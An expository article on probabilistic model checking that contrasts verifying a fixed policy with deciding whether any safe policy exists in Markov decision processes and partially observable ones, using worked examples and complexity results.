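# Checking a fixed policy versus deciding whether any safe policy exists

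## Two questions about a policy, and the Markov chain it creates

Probabilistic model checking is the branch of computer science that uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate how likely the system is to go wrong. A typical quantity is the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand, an example from *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011). When a system contains an agent that chooses what to do, such as a robot or a program that schedules jobs, one can calculate either whether a particular way of choosing is safe enough or whether any safe enough way exists. The same two questions arise in research on planning in artificial intelligence, usually about reaching a goal instead of avoiding an accident.

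Checking a fixed policy is usually easy. Deciding whether any safe policy exists can be easy, very hard or impossible for any algorithm, depending on details of the model that look minor, such as whether the agent can tell two places apart.

### Models, policies and requirements

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and each state has one or more available actions. Each action in a state has a probability of leading to each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. The model lists the probabilities, and the agent sees which state it is in.

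Take a robot that has to get along a narrow ledge. The model has three states: on the ledge, across, and fallen. On the ledge the robot can move fast or carefully, and a single attempt has these probabilities:

| Action | Crosses | Stays on the ledge | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Carefully | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

"Across" and "fallen" are final. A robot that stays on the ledge tries again.

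Many agents cannot see the whole state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only an observation, which several states may share. The office robot in Boutilier, Dean and Hanks's *Decision-Theoretic Planning* can tell whether there is mail to collect only when it is in the mail room, so in the hallway the states "mail waiting" and "no mail" give it the same observation. The definition also covers sensors that sometimes err, if the sensor's reading is part of the state.

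A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action, possibly at random with stated probabilities, from what the agent has seen so far. Forejt and colleagues list "strategy", "scheduler" and "adversary" as other names for a policy. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, or the current state in an MDP. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done. A finite-state controller, or controller for short, is between the two. It is a machine with finitely many memory states that reads an observation, picks an action and updates its memory. A memoryless policy is a controller with a single memory state.

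A requirement is a condition with a threshold, such as "the robot falls with probability at most 0.05". Some requirements have a horizon, a number of steps after which nothing counts. The ledge requirement has none, so a fall on the hundredth attempt counts as much as a fall on the first.

*Checking* means deciding whether a given policy meets a given requirement in a given model. The *existence question* is whether any policy of a given kind, such as "controllers with at most five memory states", meets the requirement in the model. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, call the two problems plan evaluation and plan existence. Other authors call checking "policy evaluation" or "policy verification".

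*Synthesis* means deciding whether a good policy exists and, if one does, producing it. For policies of bounded size, this is mostly not much more work than the existence question alone. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk point to a standard technique called self-reduction. It first checks whether a good policy exists whose first choice is "fast". If so, it keeps that choice, and if not, it tries another. It then settles the remaining choices the same way, one at a time. A modest number of existence questions is enough to find the whole policy.

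### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one action in every state. Nobody has anything left to choose, and the process simply runs, with known probabilities. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a process of this sort, the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless policy σ, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give its transition probabilities as

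P_σ(s, s′) = Σ_a P(s, a, s′) · σ(s)(a)

where σ(s)(a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. In words: average the rows of the table above, weighted by how often the policy uses each. "Always fast" keeps the first row and discards the second. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each attempt has a chain that crosses with probability 0.65, stays with 0.315 and falls with 0.035.

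If the policy is a controller with memory, each state of the chain pairs a memory state with a model state, which makes the chain larger. Ten memory states and a thousand model states give at most ten thousand pairs, so the chain stays a reasonable size as long as the controller does. The same construction works in a POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state, but the chain can include it because whoever checks the policy has the model.

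The construction also works in principle for an arbitrary history-dependent policy, but each finite history becomes a separate state, so the chain is infinite. Some of these policies need only finite memory, and they can be given a finite chain instead. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure or a risky one, and the policy takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and the safe one on every later attempt. Two memory states, "first attempt" and "later attempt", are enough to make this chain finite. Other policies need infinite memory, and for them the equations that follow have infinitely many unknowns.

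### The equations for reaching a bad state

Let x(s) be the probability that the chain, started in s, ever reaches a bad state. If s is bad, x(s) is 1. From any other state, the chain takes one step and continues from where it lands, so x(s) is the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state.

On the ledge only one state has an unknown value. For the policy "always fast",

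x = 0.15x + 0.05

because the robot falls at once with probability 0.05 and is back where it began with probability 0.15. So 0.85x = 0.05 and x = 1/17, about 0.059. For "always carefully" the equation is x = 0.48x + 0.02, so x = 0.02/0.52 = 1/26, about 0.038.

If the limit is 0.05, the fast policy fails and the careful one passes. The robot falls on a single fast attempt with probability exactly 0.05, which is within the limit. But 15% of fast attempts leave it on the ledge to try again, and the risk from these retries pushes the total probability of falling over the limit. The careful robot makes more attempts on average but still falls less often.

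In general, collect the unknowns into a vector x, the probabilities of moving between undecided states into a matrix A, and the probabilities of jumping straight to a bad state into a vector b. The system is then

x = Ax + b

and solving it is school algebra on a larger scale. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, put the cost of evaluating a policy at the order of N³ arithmetic steps for N states. A thousand states need about a billion steps, which is seconds of work. Exact fractions grow longer as the elimination goes on, but only moderately, so the total time is still bounded by a polynomial in the size of the model.

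There is one trap. Give the robot a third action, waiting, which leaves it on the ledge with probability 1. For the policy "always wait" the equation reads x = x, and every number solves it. The true answer is 0, since a robot that never moves never falls, but the algebra cannot supply that. (The example also shows how weak a bare limit on accidents can be. Waiting forever meets it perfectly and never gets the robot across.)

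The equations have exactly one solution once every state with probability 0 of reaching a bad state is removed. A graph search finds these states before any equations are written. The graph has an arrow from each state to every state it can move to with positive probability, and the search follows the arrows backwards from the bad states. Any state it never reaches has probability 0. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the uniqueness theorem in this form. PRISM, a software tool for probabilistic model checking, has two such graph steps, Prob0 and Prob1, which find the states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

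To prove uniqueness, Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* starts by supposing two solutions y and z. Subtracting one system from the other shows that the difference d = y − z satisfies d = Ad. At a state where d is largest in absolute value, d is therefore a weighted sum of its values at the next states, with weights that add up to at most 1. If that largest value is not 0, the weights must add up to exactly 1 and d must be just as large at every next state. The same then holds at those states, and so on along every path. But the graph search kept only states from which some path leads to a bad state, and A leaves out the weight of the last step into the bad state, so the weights there add up to less than 1. The largest value of d must therefore be 0, and y equals z.

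Littman, Dean and Kaelbling don't need the graph step because their model discounts future costs. Multiplying A by a discount factor below 1 makes every row sum to less than 1, which guarantees a unique solution. Safety requirements usually have no discount, because a later fall is no better than an early one.

### What each answer settles

If a fixed policy passes the check, a safe policy exists. A failed check leaves the existence question open, because a different policy may be safe. For example, the fast robot breaks the 0.05 limit, but the careful robot meets it.

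Other policies besides the careful one also pass. A robot that makes its first attempt carefully and all later ones fast needs two memory states, and so two unknowns. The probability of falling is z = 1/17 from the later attempts and y = 0.48z + 0.02, or about 0.048, from the first, so this policy passes. A robot that makes its first attempt fast and all later ones carefully falls with probability about 0.056, so it fails. A robot that picks "fast" with probability 4/9 before each attempt falls with probability exactly 0.05, so it passes if the requirement is "at most 0.05" and fails if it is "less than 0.05". Papers differ on whether to allow equality. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk require the probability of reaching the goal to be greater than the threshold, but their paper from a year earlier, *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (1997), uses "at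 least".

With the limit tightened to 0.03 and the waiting action removed, both simple policies fail, and so does every mixture tried so far. There are infinitely many policies, so testing them one at a time cannot show that they all fail. A careful attempt yields 25 crossings for every fall (0.50 against 0.02), and a fast attempt yields 16. No policy can do better than 25 crossings per fall, however it mixes the two actions and whatever memory it uses. Both actions eventually get the robot off the ledge, so the robot falls with probability at least 1/26, or about 0.038, under every policy. This is above the limit, so no safe policy exists.

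That ratio is an example of a witness, a short object that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. The obvious witness that a compliant policy exists is the policy itself. It is much less clear what a witness that none exists would look like, and in some models nobody knows of a short one.

The answer also depends on the kind of policy in the question. If a compliant memoryless policy exists, so does a compliant controller with more memory, because the extra memory can go unused. But a controller with two memory states may comply even when no memoryless policy does. This cannot happen in an MDP with a requirement like the one on the ledge, because some memoryless policy without any randomness achieves the lowest possible probability of reaching a given set of states, and another achieves the highest. Junges and colleagues cite this classical result, which does not extend to POMDPs.

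### Measuring the difficulty

Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by the resources an algorithm needs as the input grows. P is the class of problems an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can decide using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.

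P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the three are different, though nobody has proved it even for P and PSPACE. Two other classes, PP and ∃R (the existential theory of the reals), lie between NP and PSPACE. PP concerns whether more than half of a huge number of cases come out true, and ∃R concerns whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution.

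A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. It is complete for the class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. In practice, "NP-complete" means that no known algorithm is fast on every input and that finding one would be a major breakthrough. An undecidable problem is harder still, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has, although particular inputs may still be easy.

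If checking a policy takes polynomial time and the policies in question are short to write down, then the existence question is in NP, because one can guess a policy and then check it. This is only an upper bound and doesn't show that the existence question is hard. For an agent that sees the full state and can use a policy of any size, the question can be answered in polynomial time. The upper bound no longer follows when the compliant policies may be too large to write down or when checking takes more than polynomial time.

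For flat models, which list every state, checking a policy is easier than "polynomial time" suggests. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove it complete for PL (probabilistic logarithmic space), a class inside P. A problem is in PL if a program that tosses coins can answer it correctly with probability above one half, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A program can simulate a Markov chain within this limit because it has to store only the current state, which takes 20 bits for a chain with a million states.

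*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) describes PL as highly parallelizable. Repeated squaring shows why when the horizon is fixed. If T is the matrix of the chain's transition probabilities, T² gives the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly two steps, T⁴ gives them for four steps, and ten squarings give them for 1,024. Separate processors can compute all the entries of each square at the same time, so 1,024 steps of the process take ten rounds of work.

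Finding the best policy does not seem to split into parallel parts this way. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling report a 1987 result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that solving an MDP is P-complete. A fast parallel algorithm for solving MDPs would therefore give one for every problem in P, which researchers consider unlikely. So the two questions probably differ in difficulty even for an agent that observes the full state, though both can be answered in polynomial time.

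## An agent that sees the full state: the sand-castle problem

The sand-castle problem of Goldsmith and colleagues is small enough that one can answer both questions by hand. An agent on a beach wants a castle and may first dig a moat to protect it from the waves. There are four states, since a moat may or may not exist and a castle may or may not stand, and the agent sees which state it is in. It starts with neither. Both states with a castle count as the goal. At each step the agent digs or builds, with these probabilities:

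| Current state | Action | Castle | Moat, no castle | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Dig | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | Build | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Moat, no castle | Dig | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moat, no castle | Build | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A moat doubles the chance that building succeeds, but half of the failed attempts destroy it.

### Checking two plans

Planning researchers usually call a policy a plan. One plan in the paper digs twice and then builds once, regardless of whether the digging produces a moat. The agent has a moat with probability 0.5 after the first dig and 0.75 after the second. Building then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375.

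A more flexible plan digs until the moat exists, up to three times, and then builds once. All three digs fail with probability 0.125, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.46875. It digs 1.75 times on average, compared with 2 for the rigid plan, because half the time it can stop after one dig. If the castle must be built with probability at least 0.45, only the flexible plan meets the requirement.

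The flexible plan may need four steps, though, and neither plan is efficient. An agent that skips the moat and tries to build the castle twice succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, the same as the rigid plan, in two steps instead of three.

### Is there a good three-step policy?

Suppose the agent has three steps and must get a castle with probability at least 0.6. Even without random choices, there are 32 policies, because each policy consists of five choices between two actions, one at the first step and one for each of the two castle-less states at the second and third steps. With twenty steps there would be about 550 billion policies.

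Dynamic programming avoids the list by working backwards from the last step. Let V_n(s) be the highest probability of getting a castle from state s with n steps left. It is 1 if the castle already stands, and 0 if there is no castle and no time left. Otherwise

V_n(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_{n−1}(s′)

In words, the agent tries each action on paper, averages the best values of the states it may lead to, and keeps the larger average. This method is also called value iteration, and Richard Bellman introduced it in the 1950s. For the sand castle it gives:

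| Steps left | Neither: dig | Neither: build | Moat: dig | Moat: build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **0.25** | 0 | **0.5** |
| 2 | 0.375 | **0.4375** | 0.5 | **0.6875** |
| 3 | 0.5625 | **0.578125** | 0.6875 | **0.78125** |

The best values are in bold. For example, suppose the agent has no moat and two steps left. If it digs, it has an even chance of having a moat with one step left (worth 0.5) or no moat with one step left (worth 0.25), so digging is worth 0.375 on average. Building is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375.

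So the best three-step policy builds every time and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.578125. This is below 0.6, so no policy meets the requirement. Digging first succeeds with probability 0.5625. With n steps left and no moat, building first gives a success probability exactly (1/4)ⁿ higher than digging first, so digging never helps, however many steps remain. This is because a dig produces a moat only half the time, and the moat survives only half of the failed attempts to build.

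The table is also a short witness for the "no". Anyone can check it without repeating the search, by confirming that neither action gives more than the table entry when one averages the row above. The entries can also be rounded up. This gives 0.25 and 0.5 for one step, 0.44 and 0.69 for two, and 0.58 for an agent with no moat and three steps. Building from there gives at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.58, and digging at most 0.565, so the rounded table is also valid, and 0.58 is still below 0.6.

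This argument covers policies that choose actions at random or remember the past. A random choice between two actions has a value that is an average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the larger one. Memory doesn't help either, because the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

The table has one row per step, which is fine for a few thousand steps. But a horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, and its table has a billion rows. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives the horizon in digits, which means that every algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. Checking a fixed policy needs only polynomial memory if its chain is of moderate size.

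Balaji and colleagues show that the best policy for a long horizon does not always follow a simple pattern, like "build every time", unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, which few researchers expect. If it always did, an algorithm could try the simple patterns one by one and evaluate each in polynomial memory. So deciding whether a safe policy exists can be much harder than checking a fixed one, even when the agent sees the full state, if the horizon is very long and the answer has to be exact.

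### No time limit

Removing the horizon makes the problem easier again. In the original sand-castle problem the answer is trivial, because an agent that keeps building eventually gets a castle with probability 1. To make the problem nontrivial, suppose that after each step that leaves no castle, the tide comes in with probability 0.1 and ends the attempt. The question is then whether any policy can, with probability 0.8, finish the castle before the tide comes in.

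There is no last step to work backwards from, but there is also no need for separate rows, since an agent that is still on the beach always faces the same future. Let x be the highest probability of success with no moat and y the highest with a moat. Neither can be less than what any single action offers, so

- x ≥ 0.25 + 0.675x (build without a moat)
- x ≥ 0.45x + 0.45y (dig without a moat)
- y ≥ 0.5 + 0.225x + 0.225y (build with a moat)
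- y ≥ 0.9y (dig with a moat)

These numbers already include the factor 0.9 for surviving the tide. Many pairs satisfy all four inequalities, including x = y = 1. The true values are the smallest such pair, which we can find by minimising x + y. This is a linear program, which means minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling credit the formulation for MDPs to a 1963 paper by d'Epenoux. Here the solution is x = 10/13 ≈ 0.769 and y ≈ 0.868.

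The answer is therefore no, and the witness is even shorter than before. A few multiplications confirm that x = 0.77 and y = 0.87 satisfy all four inequalities. By induction on the number of steps, any pair that satisfies them is an upper bound on what a policy can achieve, so this pair rules out all policies, however much memory they have.

Every linear program has a companion program called the dual. For an MDP, the unknowns of the dual are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, so a solution describes a policy. With the tide, an agent that always builds makes an average of 40/13 (about 3.08) attempts, each with a 0.25 chance of success, so it succeeds with probability 10/13. This equals the upper bound, so always building is optimal.

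*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) derives witnesses of this sort for upper and lower bounds from a classical lemma about linear inequalities. Such a witness can be easier to check than a policy. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that someone given only a policy still has to compute the probability in its induced chain, while someone given a table of bounds only has to check the inequalities.

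Lower bounds need more care. Proving that the robot on the ledge falls with probability at least 1/26 under every policy requires the reversed inequalities, x ≤ 0.15x + 0.05 for "fast" and x ≤ 0.48x + 0.02 for "carefully", and x = 1/26 satisfies both. If the robot may also wait, the extra inequality is x ≤ x, which is always true. So 1/26 still satisfies all the inequalities, but it is no longer a valid lower bound, because a robot that waits forever never falls.

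Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, repair this with a second table, whose entries are whole numbers or infinity. Each entry bounds how many moves away the bad state can be when the agent does its best to avoid it, and a finite entry proves that the agent cannot be certain of avoiding it. On the ledge the entry is 1 if the robot has to move and infinite if it may wait. The team also wrote a checker for such tables and proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. They extended the model checker Storm to produce the tables, so anyone who runs the small checker on Storm's output does not have to trust Storm's search.

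### Finding the best policy by repeated checking

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, also answers the existence question, by checking a series of policies. In the version with the tide, a sensible-looking policy to start from is to dig when there is no moat and build when there is one. Solving its linear equations gives x = 9/13 (about 0.692) and y = 11/13 (about 0.846).

The next step is to check whether, in each state, taking a different action once and then following the old policy would do better. Building without a moat gives 0.25 + 0.675 × 0.692, or about 0.717, so the agent switches to building. The new policy has a value of 0.769 without a moat and 0.868 with one. No switch helps now, since digging without a moat would give only 0.737. This means that the values satisfy the four inequalities, so they also prove that no policy does better.

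Two checks were enough in this example, but how many are needed in general was unclear for a long time. A model with N states and M actions has up to M^N memoryless policies without randomness. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe a family of models in which a variant that changes the action in only one state per round goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) of them, which is 2⁴⁸ rounds with 100 states. In 1995 they did not know whether the usual version, which changes every state it can at once, always finishes in polynomial time. Yinyu Ye later showed that it does for a fixed discount factor, and that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have, as *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) reports.

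### How small the gap is

As the first section explained, checking a policy in a flat model is PL-complete and finding an optimal one is P-complete, so only checking is likely to have a fast parallel algorithm. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the P-completeness result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) for finite horizons no longer than a polynomial in the size of the model, and for infinite horizons with either discounting or average cost per step.

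The sand-castle table shows why the search is hard to split among processors. They can fill in a row together, but they cannot start a row until the previous one is finished. Repeated squaring works for a fixed policy but fails when the actions are still to be chosen, because there is no single best probability of getting from one state to another in two steps. An action that makes one state more likely makes another less likely, and which action is better depends on what comes later.

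If every action has only one possible outcome, the conflict disappears. The best eight-step route from A to B consists of the best four-step route to some midpoint and the best four-step route from there to B, so a version of squaring that keeps the best midpoint works. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that all three problems have fast parallel solutions in these deterministic cases. Choice and chance are therefore an obstacle only when combined.

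On an ordinary computer, the gap between the two problems hardly matters. Checking a fixed policy means solving linear equations, and deciding whether a safe policy exists means solving linear inequalities, one for each action in each state. With ten actions per state, a round of value iteration takes about ten times as long as a round for a fixed policy. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) says this is because it is fast and can handle large models.

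A bigger practical problem is deciding when to stop iterating. If an action succeeds with probability 0.0001 per attempt, an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the computed value rises by at most 0.0001 per round, so a program that stops once a round changes the value by less than 0.001 stops after the first round and reports 0.0001. *Sound Value Iteration* avoids this error by also computing the probability that the outcome is still undecided. In the sand-castle problem without the tide, the agent succeeds within ten attempts to build with probability 0.944, and the outcome is still undecided with probability 0.056, so the true value is between 0.944 and 1.

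### Why a simpler plan can be harder to find

In flat models, looking for a simple plan can be harder than looking for any plan at all. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that the existence question is NP-complete for plans that are fixed sequences of actions, such as "dig, dig, build". Checking one of these plans is still PL-complete.

The proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem. The example formula is (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), where each bracketed part is a clause. The agent's first action moves it to a random clause. The agent must then assign true or false to each variable in order, and the model records whether any of these values makes the clause true. The last action leads to the goal if the clause is true and to a dead end otherwise.

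A plan that sets x₁ and x₃ to true reaches the goal whichever clause comes up, while one that sets x₁ to true and x₃ to false reaches it only for the first clause, so with probability 1/2. In general, with m clauses, a fixed sequence reaches the goal with probability above 1 − 1/m exactly when its values make every clause true. Deciding whether such values exist is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

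In this model, an agent that reacts to the state always reaches the goal, because it sees which clause came up and picks a value that makes that clause true. This holds even for a formula like "x₁ and not x₁", where no fixed sequence does better than 1/2. Dynamic programming therefore gives the value 1, which is a correct upper bound for fixed sequences but too loose to serve as a short witness for a "no". Nobody knows of a short witness that works for every formula. The sand-castle problem avoids this difficulty because its best three-step policy, building three times, is already a fixed sequence.

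Plans that may react but have to be small lead to the same difficulty, although the published results appear to conflict. A looping plan is a controller whose memory states are the steps of the plan. Each step has one action, and the next step depends on the state the agent sees after acting. The 1997 conference paper by Goldsmith and colleagues lists the existence question for looping plans in flat models as P-complete, but their 1998 journal paper lists it as NP-complete.

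The journal paper also settles the matter by proving that the question is NP-complete in general, but P-complete if the plan may have at least as many steps as the model has states or actions, whichever is fewer. The 1997 and 1998 results probably differ because the question changed. The 1997 question was whether any plan of polynomial size works, and a plan of that size can have a step for every state. In the 1998 question, the size limit was part of the input and could be small.

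The formula above shows the effect of the limit. Its model has 19 states and 8 actions: "start", "end", and two for each of the three variables. Every successful run uses five actions in a set order. A five-step plan needs all its steps for those actions, so it cannot adapt to the clause and is no better than a fixed sequence. An eight-step plan, with one step for each action, can include both values of every variable, so the agent can choose between them when it sees the clause. Any memoryless policy fits into such a plan, and linear programming finds the best one.

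Checking can even be harder than deciding whether a safe policy exists. Some planning programs produce partially ordered plans, which fix the actions but leave part of their order open. One such plan for the sand-castle problem has three digs and two builds and requires at least two digs before any build. Two sequences fit this plan. Digging three times and then building twice succeeds with probability 0.65625, and putting the last dig between the two builds raises this to 0.671875.

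If the value of a partially ordered plan is that of its best ordering, checking the plan requires a search, and Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that this is NP-complete. If the value is the average over all orderings, checking is PP-complete, which is probably harder. Deciding whether any plan beats the threshold is NP-complete under both definitions. Whenever a partially ordered plan beats the threshold, at least one of its orderings does too, so it is enough to look for a fixed sequence, which is easy to check.

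## An agent that cannot tell two places apart: controllers with bounded memory

The agent on the beach always knows whether it has a moat. Lacking that kind of knowledge changes even a very small problem. Suppose a robot starts in cell L, with cell R to its right. It must move right into R and then up to the goal, and any other move is fatal. Its camera shows the same picture in both cells, so it observes "corridor" in each.

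A robot that could see its position would move right in L and up in R, and would reach the goal with certainty. A memoryless policy has to pick a single action for "corridor". If it picks "right", the robot gets to R, moves right again and dies. If it picks "up", "left" or "down", the robot dies on its first move. So all four deterministic memoryless policies reach the goal with probability 0. (A robot that tosses a coin before each move does a little better, but such policies bring complications of their own.)

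One bit of memory solves the problem completely. The robot starts with the bit at 0, moves right and sets it to 1. When the bit is 1, it moves up. One bit is also enough for an optimal policy in McCallum's maze, a larger test problem from 1993, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) note in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

Whether a safe policy exists depends on how much memory the agent may have. With unlimited memory, the question is undecidable in general. Littman and colleagues also give a practical reason for a limit, which is that it matters little whether a plan exists if it is too large to write down. The usual compromise is to fix the number of memory states in advance and ask whether any controller of that size meets the requirement.

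### From a controller to a chain

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, define a controller by four things: a finite set Q of memory states, the memory state q₀ in which it starts, an action rule γ and a memory rule δ. If the controller is in memory state q and observes z, then γ(q, z) gives its action, and δ(q, z, a) gives its next memory state after action a. Both rules may return probabilities. In a deterministic controller they return a single action and a single memory state, so the whole controller fits in a table. The robot's controller has two rows that matter:

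| Memory state | Observation | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corridor | Right | 1 |
| 1 | Corridor | Up | 1 |

The states of the induced chain are again pairs (s, q) of a world state and a memory state. If O(s) is the observation in state s, the chain moves from one pair to another with probability

P((s, q), (s′, q′)) = Σ_a γ(q, O(s))(a) · P(s, a, s′) · δ(q, O(s), a)(q′)

The three factors are the probabilities that the controller picks the action, that the action moves the world to s′, and that the controller switches to q′. In an example from the same paper, they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Only one action leads to the new pair, so the transition has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. For a deterministic controller, the first and last factors are always 0 or 1.

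Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that "right" in cell L moves it to R with probability 0.9 and leaves it in L with probability 0.1. The world has four states (L, R, goal and dead) and the controller has two memory states, which makes eight pairs. Four of these have "goal" or "dead" as the world state, so their probabilities of success are 1 or 0. The other four give the equations

- x(L, 0) = 0.9 · x(R, 1) + 0.1 · x(L, 1)
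- x(R, 1) = 1
- x(L, 1) = 0
- x(R, 0) = 0

so the robot succeeds with probability 0.9. The last pair never comes up, because the robot cannot be in R before it has made a move.

In general there are |S| · |Q| unknowns instead of |S|. The time needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the number of memory states makes the check take about eight times as long. With a thousand world states and ten memory states, the check takes about 10¹² steps, which is still feasible.

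One can also reduce controllers with memory to memoryless policies by putting the memory state into the world, letting the agent observe it, and making "switch to memory state q′" part of each action. In the enlarged POMDP the robot has eight actions for each observation, such as "move right and set the bit to 1", and a memoryless policy for it is exactly a one-bit controller for the original. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) traces this construction back to a 1993 paper by Littman. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) states that, when randomization is allowed, some controller with k memory states meets the requirement in a POMDP exactly when some memoryless policy meets it in the enlarged version. Methods for finding memoryless policies therefore also find controllers with memory, though they must work on a larger model.

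### Guess and check

A deterministic controller is short to write down. With three memory states and five observations, its table has 15 rows. If there are four actions, each row holds one of 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of an action and a next memory state, which fits into four bits. The whole controller therefore fits into 60 bits.

Since checking is fast too, the existence question is in NP, with the table as the witness. Computer scientists call this argument "guess and check".

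The first of the argument's two conditions is that the numbers stay short, because a polynomial number of arithmetic steps can still take exponential time if the fractions grow exponentially long. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that, for policies that run for a fixed number of steps, the integers in the calculation need at most on the order of N³ bits, where N is the number of bits needed to write down the model.

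The second condition concerns how the question states the memory limit. A limit of 1,000,000,000 memory states takes only ten digits to write, but a controller of that size has at least a billion rows, so its table is no longer a short witness. Junges, Jansen and colleagues therefore assume that the input gives the limit in unary, with a limit of k written as k strokes, and Bovy and colleagues assume that the limit is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Long horizons raised a similar problem for the agent on the beach.

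### Why the search is hard

Michael Littman showed in 1994 that the question is also NP-hard, and Lusena and colleagues present a version of the proof that needs only memoryless policies. The proof turns a logical formula into a maze in which choosing a policy means choosing true or false for each variable.

They use a formula with two clauses to illustrate a related proof, and it works here too:

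(not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄)

The maze has one state for each appearance of a variable in a clause, six in all, plus the goal and a dead end. In each of the six states the agent observes only the name of the variable, not the clause. Its two actions are "true" and "false". It starts at the first variable of the first clause. If its action makes that part of the clause true, it moves to the next clause, or to the goal after the last clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, or to the dead end if none are left.

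| State | Observation | "True" leads to | "False" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, x₁ | x₁ | Clause 1, x₃ | Clause 2, x₁ |
| Clause 1, x₃ | x₃ | Clause 2, x₁ | Clause 1, x₄ |
| Clause 1, x₄ | x₄ | Clause 2, x₁ | Dead end |
| Clause 2, x₁ | x₁ | Goal | Clause 2, x₂ |
| Clause 2, x₂ | x₂ | Clause 2, x₄ | Goal |
| Clause 2, x₄ | x₄ | Goal | Dead end |

A policy that answers "true" to x₁ and x₃ and "false" to x₂ and x₄ fails to satisfy clause 1 at x₁, then satisfies it at x₃. In clause 2, its answer to x₁ leads straight to the goal. A policy that answers "false" to x₁ and x₄ and "true" to x₂ satisfies clause 1 immediately, but none of its three answers satisfies clause 2, so it reaches the dead end.

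In general, the agent gets past a clause exactly when its answers make some part of that clause true, so it reaches the goal exactly when they make the whole formula true. Because the two states labelled x₁ look alike, a memoryless policy must give the same answer in both, just as a variable must have the same value throughout a formula. A formula with m clauses of three parts each gives a maze with 3m + 2 states, which a program can write down quickly. A fast algorithm for finding memoryless policies would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula of this shape can be satisfied.

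The two-cell robot is the simplest unsatisfiable case of this construction. Its formula is "x and not x", where moving right means x is true and moving up means x is false. The other two moves are always fatal. L is the clause "x", R is the clause "not x", and no value of x gets the robot through both.

The maze has no randomness, so each deterministic policy reaches the goal with probability 1 or 0. The question is therefore equally hard whether the policy must reach the goal with probability 1, at least 0.9, or above 0.

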